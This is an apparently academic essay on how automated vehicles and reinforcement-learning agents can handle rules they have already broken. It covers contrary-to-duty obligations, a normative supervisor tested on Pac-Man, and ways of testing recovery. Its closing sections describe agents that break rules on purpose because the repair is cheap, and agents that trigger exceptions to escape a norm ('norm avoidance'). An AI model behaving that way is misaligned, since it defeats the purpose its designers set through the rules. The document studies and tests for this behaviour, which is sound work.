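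An accident triggers these duties regardless of fault. A driver who was hit by somebody else may have broken no rule but still has to stop. The British duty to report also applies when nobody was there to ask for details. Strictly speaking, then, not all of these duties are contrary-to-duty obligations. Their triggers suit a machine because a car can detect an impact more easily than it can work out who was to blame.

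Some of these acts are harder for a machine. A driverless car can stop and transmit its owner's details, but a person has to give first aid. To move aside after slight damage, the car must also correctly determine whether the damage is slight and whether anybody is underneath it, which the Cruise car in San Francisco failed to do.

### Two repairs that conflict

The German regulations also forbid removing traces of an accident before the necessary facts have been established. Moving a car aside may remove some of those traces, so the duty to move aside after an accident can conflict with the duty to preserve them.

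The same can happen in the junction if two people write the rules. One of them writes "not beyond ⊗ clear". The other is thinking of collisions and writes "not beyond ⊗ not clear", so that the car stays where it is as evidence. Governatori and Rotolo have an inference rule for this case:

from "Γ ⇒ a ⊗ b" and "Δ ⇒ a ⊗ not b", infer "Γ, Δ ⇒ a"

They hold that each repair makes the other meaningless, leaving only the primary obligation that both norms share. They do not regard this as a contradiction. For the stranded car, however, that obligation is "not beyond", which every option already violates, so two repairs that are each reasonable alone together give the car no guidance.

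A designer can avoid this by narrowing one of the triggers, so that the duty to stay put applies only after an impact, or by ranking the two rules. Defeasible deontic logic, the family of logics that includes the 2019 and 2021 systems, supports ranking directly. In these logics, a rule's conclusion holds unless an exception or a higher-ranked rule applies.

### A wrongly detected trigger

A reparational rule can do harm if the machine misjudges its situation. If the car is waiting lawfully behind the line but locates itself 3 metres beyond it, Rule S makes it drive through a red light, which it would not have done under Rule P alone. The opposite error does no additional harm, because a car that is beyond the line but locates itself behind it stays where it is, as it would without Rule S.

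How much evidence the car needs should therefore depend on the action. It needs strong evidence to drive forwards, such as agreement between its position on a map and a camera view of the line behind it. It needs less to stay still and warn others, because doing so does little harm if the car is actually behind the line. In the chain, however, the duty to warn applies only after the car has failed to clear the junction, so a designer who wants the car to warn others when it is unsure of its position has to write a separate rule.

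### Frameworks that judge a car afterwards

Recent systems for automated vehicles represent violations explicitly, but mostly to assess them later. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, December 2025) encodes the junction rules of the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software translates into the programming language Prolog. Before acting, the car can query the rules, for example to check whether it may enter the junction.

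Two other kinds of agent deal with violations. Detectors, such as speed cameras, record what the car did but not why. A validator, acting as a police officer or judge, receives the detector's record and the car's own account of the situation, then decides whether to impose a penalty or accept mitigating circumstances, such as making room for an emergency vehicle.

A car that breaks a rule loses points as a penalty. In the published code, it may break a rule only if it has at least as many points as the penalty, and its willingness to break rules then falls by the same proportion as its points. For example, a car with 12 points and a willingness of 0.4 that breaks a rule with a 3-point penalty ends up with 9 points and a willingness of 0.3. This works like the prices discussed earlier, and it affects only later decisions. Losing points gives a car already in the junction no more reason to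 leave than to stay.

The encoded rules do not fill this gap either. The obligation to stop behind the line applies if the car is at the junction and detects both a stop sign and a solid white line. If the car has passed the sign and no longer detects it, the system derives no duty to stop, and the published rules contain no later duty to replace it. In one version of the rule, any justification, such as rushing a patient to hospital, also counts as an exception. This removes the obligation, so the car has violated nothing and nothing would trigger a repair. Sartor and Wyner describe this part of the system as work in progress.

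*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) describes an earlier version with the same division of labour. In a simulation with three roads and two intersections, monitors log potential violations and validators later decide which to punish. Both versions assume the car's sensors are correct, so neither addresses wrongly detected triggers.

The format could also guide a car after a violation. Since the car already queries the rules before it acts, a designer could add the sentence "a vehicle must clear the junction forwards if the vehicle is beyond the line and the light is red and the way is free". This would give the car a duty to act on, in addition to the record it submits.

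### The normative supervisor

The normative supervisor, the program that led the merchant along the desired path, uses rules in this way. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, built it for agents that have already learned how to perform a task. At each step it works as follows:

1. The agent sends the supervisor its current state and a list of possible actions.
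2. The supervisor translates these into facts and combines them with the norms, which the designer has written in defeasible deontic logic.
3. A theorem prover works out which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the actions that do not comply, and the agent's policy chooses the best of the rest.
5. If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil".

The supervisor's last step still selects an action in a state where a classical shield might block every action. The supervisor assumes in turn that each possible action is obligatory and runs the prover again. For each action, it counts the rules that the prover applied and subtracts the number of rules that the assumption defeated. It selects the action with the highest score, and the policy breaks ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian author who discussed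 conflicts between Vedic commands and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

This score counts rules regardless of how much harm each violation causes. Splitting one prohibition into three could triple its influence, even though the agent's duties would be the same. A designer therefore has to check the choices the score produces, particularly when the norms differ greatly in importance.

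### Pac-Man and the merchant under supervision

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man with a norm against eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games without supervision, an agent that had learned to eat ghosts for points averaged 1.74 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, the same agent averaged 0.043. It won about 91% of games in both cases, but its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210 because it ate fewer ghosts.

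They proved that the player can always comply with this norm unless it is in a passage between two ghosts or a ghost blocks the only way out of a dead end. For these cases, they added a contrary-to-duty obligation that requires the player to stand still if it does eat a ghost. They tested the obligation on a recorded position where moving east, moving west and stopping all risked eating a ghost, and the supervisor allowed only stopping. This confirms that the obligation works as intended in one position, but they did not measure how it performs over many games.

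Two other sets of norms gave the agent more freedom after a violation. One let a player that had eaten one ghost eat any others. The agent broke this norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 under the plain ban. The other allowed it to eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first, and the agent broke the norm 57 times and ate 68 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think that the rewards for later ghosts drew the agent into positions where it could not avoid eating the first. The extra ghosts are expected, since the norms permitted them. The rise in first violations is small enough to be chance, so it is only weak evidence for their explanation.

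Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor succeeded with the pacifist merchant, where both compliance formulas had failed, because it re-evaluates the norms at every step. In the first dangerous area, every action violates the ban on being in danger, but unloading at least fulfils the duty to negotiate. At the later fork, the safe route complies with both norms, so the supervisor does not need to find a lesser evil.

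### What the supervisor costs

Running a theorem prover at every step takes time. In the Pac-Man tests, which rarely involved more than 50 rules, the prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 97 on a laptop. When no action complied, evaluating the alternatives took an average of 45.6 milliseconds and at most 114. The supervisor is therefore about 40 times slower on average in the states where a prohibition gives no guidance. The driving controller with tiered slacks had 100 milliseconds for its entire plan. A car would also need many more rules than Pac-Man, and its steering and braking are not a short list of actions that can be checked one by one.

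The supervisor depends on what the agent can observe, and even correct information can go out of date within a step. In the game, the player and a ghost can enter the same cell just as the player picks up a pellet that makes ghosts edible. The player then eats the ghost, even though the action complied with the norms when the supervisor checked it.

A more basic limitation is that the supervisor checks one action at a time without looking ahead, so it can approve a series of lawful steps that lead to a position with no lawful way out. The merchant can get trapped this way because it cannot return to the cell it has just left.

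The policy does not take the supervisor into account. Neufeld and colleagues showed the effect of this by forbidding Pac-Man to enter the cells with the pellets that make ghosts edible. Pac-Man can win without these pellets, but it won only 13.9% of games. The ban created new places where ghosts could trap it. The policy also kept recommending moves into the forbidden cells, and when the supervisor blocked them, the next-best action was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. Neufeld and colleagues concluded that an agent might do better to learn its task and its norms together, the approach they later took with restraining bolts.

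## Testing a system from states in which a rule is already broken

Rule S has no effect on a car that never crosses the stop line on red. Most tests start in a lawful state and check whether the system breaks a rule, so they reveal little about what it does after breaking one. To find out, a tester has to start the system in a state where a rule is already broken. The tester should also check whether the system exploits its own repair rules and exceptions.

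### Why lawful starting states are not enough

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates traffic scenarios for several self-driving cars at once. The software rejects any scenario in which a car could not reach its goal without breaking a traffic rule. It then counts collisions, speeding and failures to obey traffic lights and stop signs. This is a sensible way to find out whether cars break rules or crash, but the count does not distinguish a car that runs a red light and clears the junction from one that runs it and stops in the middle.

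A conditional rule also passes automatically if its condition never occurs, which verification researchers call vacuity. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes how software can detect this by checking, for each rule of the form "if q, then p", whether q ever occurred while it could have affected the result. If 1,000 runs satisfy Rule S but all also satisfy G(not beyond), those runs have not tested Rule S. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers include vacuity checks as standard, but most of the hand-written checks that developers apply to AI agents have no equivalent.

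Learned policies add another uncertainty because their training data may contain few violations. *AutoAgent0* (2026) warns that a driving policy trained largely on normal driving may fail to propose corrective actions in other states. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), however, describes a policy trained in a driving simulator on recordings that began at most 0.25 metres and 3 degrees out of line. The policy sometimes left the road and steered back, although the recordings had not shown it how to recover from such large deviations.

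A shield can hide whether a policy has learned to follow a rule. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas trained agents in small grid worlds to maximise reward while a shield blocked forbidden actions. The agents never took a forbidden action, but without the shield their policies would have met the obligation with an average probability below 0.2. Some shields allow every action outside their winning region, so the policy alone determines what the agent does there.

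### Building the starting states

A tester can proceed as follows:

1. List the primary rules and write the secondary duty next to each one.
2. For each primary rule, build several starting states that violate it, varying the details on which the secondary duty depends.
3. Run the complete system from each state, including any shield and default response.
4. Record whether and when the violation ends, whether the system meets the secondary duty, and whether it obeys the primary rule at the next opportunity.

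Even the first step exposes a gap in the junction example. Rule P has a secondary duty, but nothing specifies what a car should do if it is already reversing in breach of Rule Q.

For Rule P, the tester could start the car 1, 3 and 11 metres beyond the line, with the way free and with it blocked. The route should continue to a second red light, or the test cannot show whether the car still obeys Rule P. From 3 metres beyond the line with the way free, four possible behaviours give these results:

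| Behaviour | Violation ends after | Meets Rule S | Stops at the next red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays until the light turns green | 10 seconds | no | yes |
| Reverses | 2 seconds | no | yes |
| Clears the junction, then runs the next light | 3 seconds | yes | no |
| Clears the junction, then stops at the next light | 3 seconds | yes | yes |

Only the last behaviour is right, and no single column identifies it. The third is what the weak compliance formula allows.

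A simulator can place the car directly beyond the line, but then the software has no record of the crossing. The tester should also drive the car over the line with the monitor running, because the monitor's verdict can depend on when it started. Both tests are useful because a real car can end up in the junction with or without a record of the crossing.

*Race to Recovery* (2026) reports tests of the second kind on a real vehicle. A recorded sequence of control inputs first put the car into a difficult state, such as rotating into a sideways slide. The controller under test then took over and tried to recover. A baseline controller coped with easier states but never recovered from the hardest, in which the car also pointed 36 degrees away from its intended direction. One starting state per rule would therefore be too few. Only runs that recover have a recovery time, so a controller that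 fails all the difficult runs can look fast. A fair comparison therefore uses a common set of states.

Another norm can also force the breach. In the Pac-Man experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, the player had to eat one ghost early in the game despite a ban on eating ghosts, so the researchers could count violations that the conflict did not excuse. With only these two norms, the PPO agents ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% they ate a ghost after missing the deadline for eating one.

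### Measuring recovery

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* proposes a lane-keeping test that nobody had yet run. The car starts 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, pointing straight ahead or turned 15 or 30 degrees either way. This gives 30 starting states at each point on the road. The car has recovered if, within 5 seconds and without a collision, it gets within 0.5 metres of the lane centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and stays there for 1 second. The results would show how large a deviation the policy can correct.

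Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, express the same idea as a formula. For a rule φ, it requires

(not φ) until (φ holds for a duration β), with recovery within time α

Chen and colleagues score each run with two numbers: α minus the time until recovery, and the time for which φ then holds minus β. If both are positive, the system beat both limits. They keep the numbers separate, so a quick but brief recovery and a slow but lasting one can both count as best. The formula covers only the first recovery, so it rejects a car that clears the junction, immediately rolls back in and clears it again. The simpler requirement "at some point within α, start a compliant period of length β" could accept that car. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) define corresponding measures in units of distance in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial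 Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*.

Neither number measures whether the car met its secondary duty. With φ as Rule P and α = 5 seconds, the recovery score is 3 for reversing, 2 for going forward and −5 for staying, so reversing scores best even though it is forbidden. The second number also rises while the car drives along a road without traffic lights. A tester should therefore count how many red lights the car obeys after the breach, rather than how many seconds pass before the next breach.

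### Calculating what an agent ought to do after a slip

A designer who has a complete mathematical model of the environment can check a secondary duty by calculation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this with a logic in which an agent ought to bring about a result if every policy with the highest expected reward guarantees it. The result can be probabilistic, such as avoiding a playground at least 75% of the time. Obligations in this logic follow from the reward function, so the check shows whether that function gives the agent the duties its designer intended.

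The check has three steps:

1. An algorithm calculates the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. It deletes from the model every action that this policy would not choose.
3. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates whether the required result holds in what remains, starting from a given state.

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital across a grid of squares. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7. Otherwise the wind pushes the drone in one of the other directions. They gave a checkpoint square a high reward, which creates the primary obligation to be at the checkpoint after the next move with a probability of at least 0.7. If the drone slips north towards a playground, it has a contrary-to-duty obligation to be back at the start, where it can try again, after the following move with a probability of at least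 0.6.

The best policy would never choose to go north, so the researchers forced the drone north and ran the check from the northern square. They describe this check only briefly and report no calculated probability. The slips have a total probability of 0.3, so the drone can reach a square with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7 only by aiming for it. The two checks therefore only test whether the best policy heads for the checkpoint from the start and heads for the start from the northern square.

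The method can handle much larger models. For a pole-balancing task with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, reported checks of obligations took between 21 and 25 seconds on an older processor. Its main limits concern what it checks:

- **The model:** the designer must know the probability of every outcome, which is unrealistic for a junction with human drivers.
- **The trained agent:** the algorithm checks the best policy, and a trained agent may have learned a worse one. As *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes of a related logic, having an obligation is not the same as meeting it.
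- **Ties:** the algorithm keeps only one policy if several are equally good. If staying in the junction and going forward had the same expected reward, the algorithm might keep the policy that goes forward and wrongly report a duty to clear the junction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that a modified version could require every optimal policy to pass.
- **Memory:** the policy depends only on the drone's current square. A drone that reached the northern square lawfully would have the same duty as one that slipped there. A designer who wants different duties has to record the violation as part of the state, as normative restraining bolts do.

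### Breaking a rule because the repair is cheap

A system can pass all these tests and still break rules deliberately, because it scores clearing the junction or incurring a penalty as better than waiting. A test for this starts the car behind the line with the light red, the way clear and enough room to stop, then increases the gain from running the light in steps. A car with a soft constraint may run the light only when the wait is long, so a test with only short waits would miss the problem.

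The tester can also run the same situations with the repair made easier or harder. If first breaches become more common as the repair gets easier, the system is treating the repair as permission to break the rule, which is wrong for Rule S. The tester needs to repeat the tests whenever the rewards or norms change. AIhub's article on restraining bolts explains that penalties set by trial and error do not guarantee that the best policy minimises violations.

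### Norm avoidance

An agent can also avoid breaking a rule by making the rule stop applying. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted dogs so that they would be allowed outside. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "norm avoidance" for behaviour that follows the formal rules but gets around their purpose.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives a definition for learning agents. An exception "defeats" a norm when it makes the norm inapplicable. Acting against a defeated norm is not a violation, but it counts as norm avoidance unless one of two excuses applies:

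- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no way to reach its goal that complies with the norm.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

Read literally, the definition requires both excuses, but either one is enough in the thesis's explanation and test cases. An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely.

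The proposed mitigation trains the agent to estimate violations, defeated norms and progress towards goals separately from reward. The agent then chooses actions by lexicographic priority. Alcaraz compares three versions:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and finally maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two priorities above reward: reaching goals, and then complying even with norms that something else defeated.
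- **Lex-O** works like Lex-C but accepts non-compliance if the agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to another goal.

Alcaraz applied them, along with a policy that only maximises reward, to six small cases. In the two energy cases, an agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. In the two tram cases, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late.

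| Case | Correct behaviour | Methods that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no detour | drive on the pavement | all four |
| Road blocked, detour available | take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| Agent could take less energy just to be allowed to buy more | take the optimal amount and buy none | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| Agent takes less energy to share with neighbours | share, then buy | Lex-O |
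| Tram could wait for more passengers, then speed | leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| Tram waits at a very busy stop | wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

Maximising reward alone gives the right behaviour in one case, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. These results show that the orderings work as intended, but not that they would work on a road. The outcome of every action in the cases is certain, and the designer must label the goals for Lex-C and Lex-O. The right behaviour in the fourth case is debatable, and Alcaraz suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees with the answer given. None of the methods covers two agents that defeat each other's norms.

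The junction rules also allow norm avoidance. If the duty to stop applies only to a car that is able to stop, a car could avoid the duty by accelerating towards a changing light until it can no longer stop. A tester can compare approach speeds at lights that are about to change with those at lights that stay green. More generally, the tester can train or run the agent with and without an exception, and check whether it gets into the exceptional situation more often when the exception exists.

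### Symptoms and likely causes

Different faults can produce the same behaviour, so a tester should change the suspected cause and repeat the run before settling on a diagnosis.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The car freezes beyond the line | The planner has no feasible plan, or the default is to stop |
| After one breach, the car breaks the same rule freely | The monitor does not reset, or the penalty applies only once |
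| The car repeatedly breaks a rule and repairs the breach | The repair costs less than compliance, or the planner accepts any weakly compliant plan |
| The car ends the violation but ignores the secondary duty | The penalty measures only the size or duration of the violation |
| The car recovers when placed beyond the line, but not after driving there | The monitor's record of the crossing makes every plan fail |
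| The car speeds up when a light is about to change | The car can trigger an exception by its own actions |
| Rule S passes every test | The car was never beyond the line, or the software did not detect that it was |
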